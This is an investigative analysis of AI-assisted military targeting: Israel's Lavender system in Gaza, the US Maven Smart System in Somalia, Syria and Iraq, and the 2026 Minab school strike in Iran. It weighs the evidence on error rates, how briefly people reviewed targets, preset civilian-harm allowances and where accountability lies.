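| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six officers; one, "B.", called this a peak | How many of them the air force attacked |
| A person spent about 20 seconds on each name | B., about his own work | How long his colleagues took |
| About 10 per cent of the names were wrong | Several officers, citing the internal check | Whom the checkers counted as Hamas, and whether the rate lasted |
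| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable for one junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures | How often strikes used the full allowance |

At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, which is 26 eight-hour days for one officer or less than three for ten. The army could therefore have checked the whole list this way, but this does not show that it did, and the calculation leaves out any time other people spent on the same names. B. said he did dozens of these checks a day, which would take well under an hour in total. He had other work, including estimating civilian harm. Still, a longer check was probably feasible, and the check seems to have been short because of what the army wanted from it.

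Ten per cent of 37,000 gives an estimate of 3,700 people wrongly listed, but does not directly measure how many people died. If the internal check covered 300 names (an invented figure), sampling error alone means the true number of wrong names could plausibly lie between about 2,400 and 5,000. The estimate is also reliable only if the error rate was the same throughout the list. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold, and the program then brought up police officers and civil defence workers. An error rate measured at a high threshold would be too low for the longer list. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data treated some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some mistakes as successes.

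The air force cannot have attacked all 37,000 people in the first five weeks, since it struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in that time. The officers also disagree about the dates. One, "E.", said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and then stopped to save bombs. Others said the army approved relying on Lavender about two weeks into the war. If both were right, the army would have stopped these attacks at about the time it approved the lists. Someone has probably misremembered, or the practice varied between units.

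Automation bias explains only part of this. B. trusted the program, and said he preferred its statistics to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But he and his colleagues also knew the error rate. Another officer defended the practice by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so the army had to accept some mistaken attacks. By their account, the men at the screens were following their superiors' earlier decision that a certain number of errors was tolerable.

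### The army's reply

The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives it could attack, and that analysts must independently verify every target. In its longer account, updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding and that an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It also says that neither program may be the only basis for naming a target.

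The IDF also told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. This contradicts the Unit 8200 presentation, which describes such a system and in which the speaker said the army had used it in 2021. "Lavender" might be the name of a database, with a separate program producing the scores, but the denial covered every AI system. The speaker, an army officer, is a stronger witness on this point than the army's spokesman, because he was explaining the tool to an audience before it became a scandal. The IDF's longer account makes the much narrower claim that its tools do not select targets "autonomously", and does not repeat the broader denial.

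The IDF and the soldiers could both be right about whether people checked the names. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the soldiers describe what they did during a few chaotic weeks. A soldier who listened to a voice for 20 seconds and approved the name had, formally, made a human decision. But the two accounts conflict on whether the army approved this shortcut. The officers say it did, and the IDF says its regulations forbid it. The written approval, if there was one, would show who is right, but nobody has published it.

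The army's best argument is that the film's interviewees typically knew only the early intelligence stage, before planners, lawyers and a commander had looked at the proposal, as an unnamed military source told JNS in *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, similarly calls the use of these tools "very preliminary" and describes later analysis by lawyers and senior intelligence officers in a "target room". This is a fair warning about any single analyst's story, but it is less convincing against those of Abraham's sources who served in target operation rooms, or the one who said he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. Because these sources are anonymous, however, outsiders cannot check what posts they held.

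*NAZA* adds less corroboration than one might expect from 24 interviewees. Abraham co-directed it, and much of the reporting had already appeared in +972 Magazine and elsewhere, as WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes. The interviewees also talk about different subjects, which The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticizes. The filmmakers reply that they compared the testimony with classified documents and spoke to more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

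Of these claims, the civilian-harm allowances have the firmest support from other reporting, because a separate investigation found them in military records and the IDF acknowledges that it used numerical thresholds. Human Rights Watch's work supports the existence of the scoring and home-alert tools. The 20-second and 10 per cent figures still depend on Abraham's sources.

### An allowance set before the strike

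The proportionality rule requires judging each strike by what a reasonable commander would have concluded about it. A preset allowance replaces that judgment with a simpler test of whether the expected number of civilian deaths is within a limit the army has fixed for a whole class of targets, such as junior militants. Someone in the target room still has to estimate the number of deaths, but whoever set the limit has already decided how many civilian lives the death of any junior militant is worth, without knowing who he is or who lives with him.

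The general number leaves out much that a commander would consider in a single case. One junior militant may be firing rockets every night while another drives a van. Waiting until a man leaves for work might bring the same military advantage and kill far fewer civilians, but a strike on his home would still pass the test. The number also ignores doubt about the target. If 90 per cent of the names are right and a tracked man is really at home 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), the strike has a 72 per cent chance of hitting a militant. The number was set as if every strike would bring the full advantage, but the family in the house will probably die whether or not the strike hits a militant.

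The IDF, by contrast, says that its thresholds determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. Such a threshold limits engagement authority but does not decide individual cases. Other armies use similar thresholds. Peter Gersten, an American general in the war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the threshold for a low-level commander was typically zero.

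Officers can treat the same collateral damage number as a limit or as something close to an instruction. A security official who took part in earlier Israeli operations told +972 Magazine that, in his time, a strike on a house marked "Collateral Damage 5" would not always be approved. Another source said the phrase meant permission to strike every target in the files with five or fewer expected deaths.

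An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to a separate investigation summarised by GreatReporter. B. recalled that an early limit of 15 later fell to five, which made attacks difficult because nobody could bomb a house with the whole family inside. The limit later rose again. If this is right, changing one number in a general order changed which families the air force could bomb, though nothing had changed in their houses. On this evidence, the limit probably served as permission in many attacks on junior militants, whatever the written procedure was.

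The estimate of *h* was also uncertain. The army used phone data to judge how many people had left each area, and its officers described a map of Gaza divided into 620 blocks. Soldiers told the Israeli group Breaking the Silence that the army bombed some large buildings once the data showed that about 75 per cent of the area's residents had left, according to a Le Monde report relayed by Asharq Al-Awsat. An area's average can be badly wrong for a single building. If 40 people lived in a building and three-quarters of the neighbourhood had left, the estimate would be ten, within an allowance of 15, even though all 40 might still be there.

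Attacks on senior commanders followed another pattern. On 31 October 2023 the air force bombed the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander who was in a tunnel beneath several occupied buildings. According to Common Dreams' *IDF Vets*, a former soldier told Haaretz that the decision went up to the chief of staff because intelligence officials expected hundreds of casualties. Le Monde gives a first estimate of about 300 victims and a death toll of 126, including 68 children, while the soldier put the toll at around 250. The strike was one of the deadliest of the war. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a program chose Biari, and people appear to have made the decisions at every stage.

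One interviewee in *NAZA* gives a still higher figure, saying that commanders approved a risk of 500 civilian deaths for a single target. The IDF denies that it ever planned, approved or carried out such a strike, and The Times of Israel found no supporting evidence in the film, so the claim is too weak to rely on.

Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, the fault lay in human rules and not in malfunctioning machines. His view fits the evidence about the allowances and the threshold, but it understates the software's role, because a very long list of names meant that a permissive rule could apply to far more homes. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further in the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), arguing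 that the use of such software leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. Their argument is strong if Lavender was used as Abraham's sources describe, but weaker if analysts consulted it as one source among several.

### The offices between the list and the bomb

The army's description gives every step a human owner. The testimony gives the same offices much less to do.

| Office | Role according to the army | What soldiers or the press report | Publicly named officeholder |
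|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Examines the evidence and identifies the target | Checked that a marked person was male | None |
| Authorised intelligence officer | Approves the identification | Fairly junior officers could add names to the tracking lists | None |
| Target-room staff | Plan the strike separately from the analysts | Worked under constant demands for more targets | None |
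| Legal adviser | Reviews the intelligence and the plan | The international law department approved high allowances in general | None for particular strikes |
| Approving commander | Weighs the harm and decides | Mid-ranking officers could approve up to 20 expected deaths | Rarely; Herzi Halevi was chief of staff at the time of the Jabalia strike |
| Military Advocate General | Oversees legal advice and military prosecutions | Prosecutors have opened few cases | Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, until 2025 |
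| Ministers | Set the aims of the war | The prime minister demanded more targets | Benjamin Netanyahu; Yoav Gallant as defence minister until November 2024 |

The army's chain omits some of the most consequential choices. It has no step for setting Lavender's threshold, although that setting determined how many people an analyst would see. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He did not approve any strikes, but a man he added could become a target by going home. The officer later thought it had been a serious decision, and said that such decisions were not made at high levels.

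The legal adviser's role is also ambiguous. If a lawyer has approved an allowance of 20 civilian deaths for each strike on a junior militant, a later strike within that limit can count as legally reviewed even if no lawyer has looked at the house. The IDF says its lawyers review the intelligence and the plan before a commander decides. Both kinds of review may have taken place, but only a review of the individual strike could reveal that the target was a clerk.

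Commanders also did not always have trained staff. A former soldier told Haaretz that reservists with no background in intelligence joined the Targeting Directorate and marked people who had displayed Hamas symbols on Facebook. People did this poor work themselves, so removing Lavender would not have corrected it.

Political pressure is harder to document. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from Turkey's state broadcaster, relays a +972 account of a cabinet meeting 48 hours into the war. Halevi reported 1,500 targets struck, Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that these were the approved ones. Netanyahu then said he did not care about targets and told him to flatten buildings. The account is second-hand and the broadcaster is openly hostile to Israel, but the account matches B.'s memory of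 superiors shouting for more targets. If it is accurate, the prime minister approved no individual strike but pressed for a rate of attack too high for slow checking.

Whoever wrote the allowances may be easier to hold legally responsible than the analysts, because the rule on proportionality also binds planners. A prosecutor would not need the doctrine of command responsibility to convict a general who had himself ordered unlawful attacks, but would still have to prove that the order led to such attacks and that he had the necessary intent.

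### Proceedings

The General Staff's fact-finding mechanism is Israel's main route to a criminal case. It examines exceptional incidents and passes its findings to the Military Advocate General. That office also supervises the lawyers who advise on targeting, so it may have to investigate a rule that its own staff approved. According to Le Monde, the army had referred about 150 incidents to military prosecutors, who had opened criminal proceedings in at least two. TRT Haber, again relaying +972, gives a similar count for August 2026 and adds that no senior officer had stood trial. The 150 referrals amount to one for every hundred targets that the army says it struck in the first 35 days alone.

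The army has disciplined officers over particular attacks. In April 2024 it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders after drone strikes killed seven workers from the aid group World Central Kitchen. It blamed people for misidentification and breaches of procedure, and did not mention Lavender or Gospel.

The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant on 21 November 2024. The allegations centre on starvation and the denial of aid, but also include responsibility as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. The judges did not mention targeting software in their public summary. Hearings in South Africa's genocide case against Israel began at the International Court of Justice on 11 January 2024. The case is against the state, and the Court has no power to convict an officer. Later that month, in its first order, the Court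 told Israel to prevent acts of genocide but did not decide whether it had committed any. A UN commission, which also cannot convict anyone, has since concluded that it had.

No publicly known disciplinary, criminal or international case is about the use of Gospel, Where's Daddy? or Lavender. Nobody is known to have lost a post over a threshold, an error rate or a preset allowance.

Such a case would be difficult to bring because the army holds everything an investigator would need: the person's score on the day he died, the threshold and allowance then in force, and the name of the officer who approved the strike. According to the +972 report that TRT Haber relays, once people marked by the software were dead, the army also recorded them as "terrorists", which would hide the program's mistakes in the army's own statistics. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication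 of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. The soldiers who worked with these systems could fill some of the gaps, but Netanyahu has demanded the prosecution of those who spoke in *NAZA*, and one of them said on camera that Israel would jail him.

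## Project Maven: target detection in United States strikes, 2017 to 2026

The United States also has software that proposes targets, and its officials have shown more of it in public than Israel has shown of Lavender or Gospel. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and helps staff choose targets and weapons and turn those choices into orders. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated it on video in March 2026. Outsiders know much less about the results, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved the software.

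### From labelled video to a map of targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search thousands of hours of drone video. People labelled objects in the images, and engineers used these examples to train programs to find similar objects in new footage. The Pentagon described the project as an intelligence tool, but according to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), its leader, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers wanted it for targeting from the outset. Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, based her book on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents. Cukor had not entirely hidden this aim. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* quotes him as saying that people and computers would together help "weapon systems to detect objects".

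Google worked on the early software but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018, and Cukor turned to Palantir. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment, Manson recalls that Cukor wanted a kind of Google Earth for war, with a white dot on the map that an officer could click on and target. Unlike a box drawn on a video, which only shows an analyst where to look, the dot would have coordinates that a gun crew could use.

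In 2020, General Michael Kurilla, commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, directed it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps". In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, programs picked out potential targets and staff passed them digitally to a unit that could fire on them (MeriTalk, 2024). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps first tested the Maven Smart System in August 2020, that the test did not go especially well, and that by 2022, 20 people could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. Many of the 2,000 were probably moving data between systems, but some could also have noticed mistakes.

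The corps also added satellite images. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how, once an algorithm has processed an image, its detections (missile launchers, towed guns, radars, ships) appear live to the whole staff. An artillery officer can therefore see a suspected launcher at the same time as the specialist image analysts. By Manson's count, more than 150 data feeds ran into Maven by 2026.

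US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tried a program that suggested attack plans and weapons, but it did worse than people, according to a Bloomberg interview relayed in Maruccia's *The US Department of Defense is using ML algorithms* (February 2024). In 2026, Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* listed matching munitions to targets as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and assessing damage, though no published test shows what had improved.

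An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets American forces could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that language models had then raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026) names Anthropic's Claude among these models. The 5,000 figure, about one target every 17 seconds, describes capacity and comes only from that official. Kurilla, who later led Central Command, has given a lower figure on the record, over 1,000 targets every 24 hours with room for more.

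Sources disagree about what Claude contributes. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several people familiar with operations in the 2026 war against Iran, who said tools like Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders. Defense One argues that Claude is an add-on that coordinates Maven's other programs and does not recommend targets itself. Both accounts could be right if an officer asks Claude a question in ordinary words and the other programs find the targets that appear in its answer.

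Some accounts say Claude also ranks targets and drafts the justification for a strike, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have confirmed this. Ranking does not require a language model. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that decision-support software can give an artillery officer priorities for engagement, among other things.

### Where a person clicks

Stanley's demonstration is the best official description of the workflow, although a former senior defence official called it an "extended Palantir commercial" in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The first three columns of the table below are based on what Stanley said, and the last lists what he left out.

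| Step | What the software does | What a person does | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Shows an object on the map | Clicks on it to make it a "detection" | Whether anyone has to check it against another source first |
| Workflow | Carries the detection to the staff who will consider it | Decides to pursue it | Which officer makes this decision |
| Course of action | Proposes ways to attack and the aircraft or unit to use | Selects one | How often staff reject every proposal |
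| "Actioning" | Moves the chosen plan towards execution in the same system | Starts this step | Whether the software blocks it until an authorised officer has approved |

A person acts at every step, but Stanley did not identify any click as the legal approval of an attack. He went from the detection to "once you have that decision" in a single sentence. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, decision-support software can also write an order in the right format and send it to the unit, so people may have little left to do after the approval.

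The approval has to come from an older process that surrounds the software, which Defense One describes, drawing on The Economist's Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places to avoid, such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units. Pentagon policy requires people to select all the targets.

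It would help to know whether the commander and the lawyer examine targets one at a time or in batches. The XVIII Airborne Corps wanted Maven to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to a Georgetown University study quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. One person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. Several officers could share the work, and not every tactical decision is an approval to fire, but the goal is hard to reconcile with examining every target carefully. Manson told GZERO Media that the military's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding.

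### Somalia, before and after

In December 2017 the Pentagon introduced Maven at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces fighting the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab were stationed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after. The numbers of strikes and deaths come from Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and the date of the introduction comes from Manson's book. The counts and fractions below come from a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the ratios are calculated from them.

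| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Airwars gives each incident a range of deaths and grades the evidence, and the totals use the low end of each range. For a strike at Ceel Buur on 1 April 2018, Airwars (2018) lists two to four civilians killed, including a woman and a child. Africa Command, which runs American operations in most of Africa, denied civilian deaths for a year and then admitted them. General Stephen Townsend, who later led the command, wrote in 2017, while commanding the coalition in Iraq and Syria, that Airwars' assertions were "often unsupported by fact", as quoted in Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows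 the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

Most of the rise in civilian deaths accompanied a rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. The evidence for a higher toll per strike is weaker. The published fractions imply that roughly 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a difference in rates that large would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

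The number of strikes has other possible explanations. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This meant the military no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Africa Command instead attributed the number to its Somali partners getting better at gathering information and finding targets.

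The increase also seems to have begun before Maven arrived. *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019) reports that Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, more than half of the 64 that Airwars recorded for the two years before Maven. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since Airwars includes strikes the military has not confirmed, but they suggest that the looser rules had an effect within months. The "before" period therefore mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones.

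None of this rules out Maven as a cause of the rise in civilian deaths. It was meant to find more targets faster, so it may have caused some of the extra strikes, and adjusting for the number of strikes would remove that effect from the comparison. A better method would compare strikes that used a Maven detection with strikes from the same months that did not. The Pentagon keeps that information secret, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI across enough cases. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate about the order of events but easy to misread as a finding about the cause. Shabibi's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, holds up better. Advocates claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but the Somalia case provides no evidence for that claim.

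The software's performance in Somalia is also uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's account of Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia.

"Detection accuracy" could also mean either the share of real trucks that the program finds or the share of its detections that really are trucks. Under the first meaning, a program at 30 per cent misses seven trucks in ten, and the main effect is that the attacker has fewer targets. Under the second, seven in ten detections are false, and a tired analyst could accept any of them by mistake. No comparable figure for the current software appears to be public. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports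 that more than 1,500 algorithms were reduced to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, a sign of how selective the software's users had to be.

Cukor accepted such weaknesses. He argued that the military could improve AI for the battlefield, and teach soldiers to use it, only by deploying it there before it was reliable. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson adds that a mistake there carried lower operational risks, which must mean risks to the Americans.

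### Strikes in Syria and Iraq

Investigators can connect a Maven detection to a particular strike in one case. On an October night in 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Friends were driving Barakat, a farm worker, home from an olive press. He lost his right arm, and his friends Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died.

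The software correctly detected a vehicle, as its designers intended, and an accuracy test would have counted the detection as a success. The dispute is over who was in the vehicle and whether it threatened the raid, and a program that detects vehicles cannot determine either. The commander held engagement authority and used it, but he might not have known about the vehicle without the program. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR but never released the results. No one is publicly known to have faced discipline.

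In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, made the first large official disclosure. She said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The targets included rockets, missiles, drones and militia facilities. She said that every step involving AI ended with human validation. According to Maruccia, the military began using the technology in combat after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. This seems to conflict with Barisha and with Manson's report that Maven reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017. Moore may have meant the change from experiments to routine use, which she described as shifting "into high gear".

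Moore made this statement on the record as a responsible official, and nothing public contradicts it. But "validation" could mean confirming that an object is a rocket launcher, or checking who is nearby and whether an attack would be lawful. At Barisha, the first kind of validation would have confirmed the detection without protecting anyone in the vehicle. Moore also did not disclose how long a validation took or how often a person rejected a detection. Without a rejection rate, outsiders can't judge how much the checks changed.

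### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September. That status gives the system its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. According to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, oversight was to move within 30 days from the NGA to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which Stanley leads, and the Army would handle future contracts with Palantir. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline.

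The order mainly made an existing arrangement permanent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, already used Maven. The Pentagon had signed a contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024 and raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Feinberg's order concerns Palantir's platform, not the NGA's part of the project, which Palantir has said had already become a programme of record, called simply Maven, in 2023.

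Making Maven a programme of record could improve training. Emelia Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services had not set up formal training for Maven because it was not a programme of record. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, according to the NGA's director at the time. The Patriot crews of 2003 had at least taken a standard course, though it taught them too little about the system's errors.

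Feinberg also wrote that the new status would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management" for the software. His order transfers the role of "authorizing official" from the NGA to the Pentagon's research and engineering office. This official authorises systems to operate on military networks and does not authorise attacks.

In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior defence official warned of a more important change, Maven's move from an intelligence platform to a command-and-control platform. As an intelligence platform, Maven proposes targets and staff take them elsewhere for review. After the change, the targeting itself could happen in Maven. Feinberg seems to want this, since he wrote that Maven would give commanders the command and control they need to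 win wars. Stanley's demonstration, in which one system carried a target from detection to "actioning", suggests that the change was already well advanced.

### Who approves, and what Palantir accepts

American officials consistently say that military commanders approve strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla at Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Neither statement identifies the rank or post that approves a particular kind of strike. The public record does not name an officer who approved the strikes in Somalia or those of February 2024.

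Politicians, rather than software, changed who held engagement authority in these years. Officers lower in the chain of command gained it in Somalia in 2017. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended a Biden-era requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formally designated war zones, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Africa Command carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, nearly double its previous record of 63, and a spokeswoman linked the increase to the new rules. The command also stopped publishing casualty estimates in the spring of 2025, which would make the Airwars comparison even harder to repeat for this period.

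Manson reports one possible exception to human approval. She writes that at least two secret weapons, one in the air and one in the water, include AI targeting systems and could select and kill targets entirely on their own in a defence of Taiwan. She does not report that anyone has used them this way.

According to Reuters, Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. When Airwars and The Intercept asked about civilian harm, a spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war. The company has referred DefenseScoop's questions about Maven to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

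The company is right that it has no engagement authority, but selecting a target means choosing among the objects its product displays, and the approving officer did not design the display or write the programs behind it. The company's general statements also do not address who must ensure the underlying data are correct. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that a commander or the commander's advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from. That standard is reasonable for a dozen targets but much more demanding for a thousand a day, drawn from more than 150 feeds that other agencies maintain. An old entry in one of those databases became central to the inquiry into the strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026.

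## The school strike at Minab, 28 February 2026

The old entry classified a site in Minab, a town in southern Iran, as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. By 2026, one building on the site had been the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school for years. On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school while children were in class. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children.

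The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but has not published its report. Most of what outsiders know about the findings comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's account as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. These officials are more credible than most unnamed sources because some of them worked on the investigation and they described failures by their own side. But they said they could share only part of what they knew, and outsiders can't check how they chose that part. An official who had opposed the Pentagon's staff cuts, for example, might give the cuts more weight than the report does. The building's history and the type of missile are more certain because satellite images, video and wreckage establish both independently of the officials.

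### The wall and the analyst's note

The school building was once part of the Guard's compound. Prospect's *The weekly constitutional* dates the separation to 2016. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public website. Archived copies place the school next to the Guard's compound, according to the Reuters story *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

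In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The site was still classified as a Guard facility when the war began. According to Lawfare, The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. It is not publicly known whether the analyst could have corrected the main database, whether a colleague ever read the note, or which office should have connected the two systems. The missing connection seems more important than any lapse by the analyst.

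A routine check could easily have missed the mistake. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* reports that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent compound. If all 12 were military, the old classification was right for 12 of the 13 buildings. A reviewer who asked only whether the site was a Guard base would have correctly answered yes.

### Through Maven to the first day's list

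In the last days of February, Pentagon officials were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Bloomberg's wording does not make clear whether a program ranked the site or staff chose it with the program's help.

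In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's objectives. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes. How much protection this removed depends on how staff had used those hours. Copying coordinates between systems would have protected no one, but staff who read files and looked at pictures might have noticed a football pitch. Checking the target against the objectives alone would not have exposed the mistake, because a building that supposedly belonged to the Guard's navy fit them.

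People still had work to do after the list was ready. The officials said the Minab site went through the same series of reviews as every other target, which the military calls the "kill chain". They said Maven came between the initial intelligence and the later stages. The officials did not describe anyone questioning whether the building was military.

Several reviews add little protection if every reviewer relies on the same record. If five people each have an even chance of spotting a mistake and check independently, all five will miss it about three times in a hundred. But if they all read the same description, and it contains no sign of a school, they will all miss the mistake every time. Two Patriot crews may have reinforced each other's mistake in this way in 2003. At Minab the problem was easier to solve, because a recent photograph would have given the reviewers an independent source.

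### The missiles and the dead

*When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis from Just Security, reports that between 170 and 264 students were present when three missiles struck in rapid succession, sometime between 10:00 and 10:45. After the first impact, according to the same analysis, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room.

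Bloomberg counts two Tomahawks, which hit the building and its grounds. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* quotes a preschool teacher, Hossniyeh Salem, who told Drop Site News that she remembered "two simultaneous sounds" and then no more. Her account fits two missiles landing close together better than a series of strikes with enough time between them to move a class. The March analysis may have counted a missile that landed elsewhere in the compound, or Salem may have missed one in the noise. The interval matters legally because the duty to cancel an attack applies once a mistake becomes apparent, and a pause of several minutes would raise the question of whether anyone was watching.

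There has been no final count of the dead (Associated Press, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, published by Gulf News). DeCamp (2026) gives the most detailed count in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*.

| Dead | Who gave the figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 students | The general prosecutor in Minab, early April | DeCamp |
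| More than 150, including at least 123 children | Bloomberg | Los Angeles Times |
| At least 165 | A legal analysis, March | Just Security |
| 168 | Iranian state media | Gulf News |
| More than 175 | Iranian officials | Stewart and Ali |
| At least 178 in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd | UN fact-finding mission, September | Gulf News |

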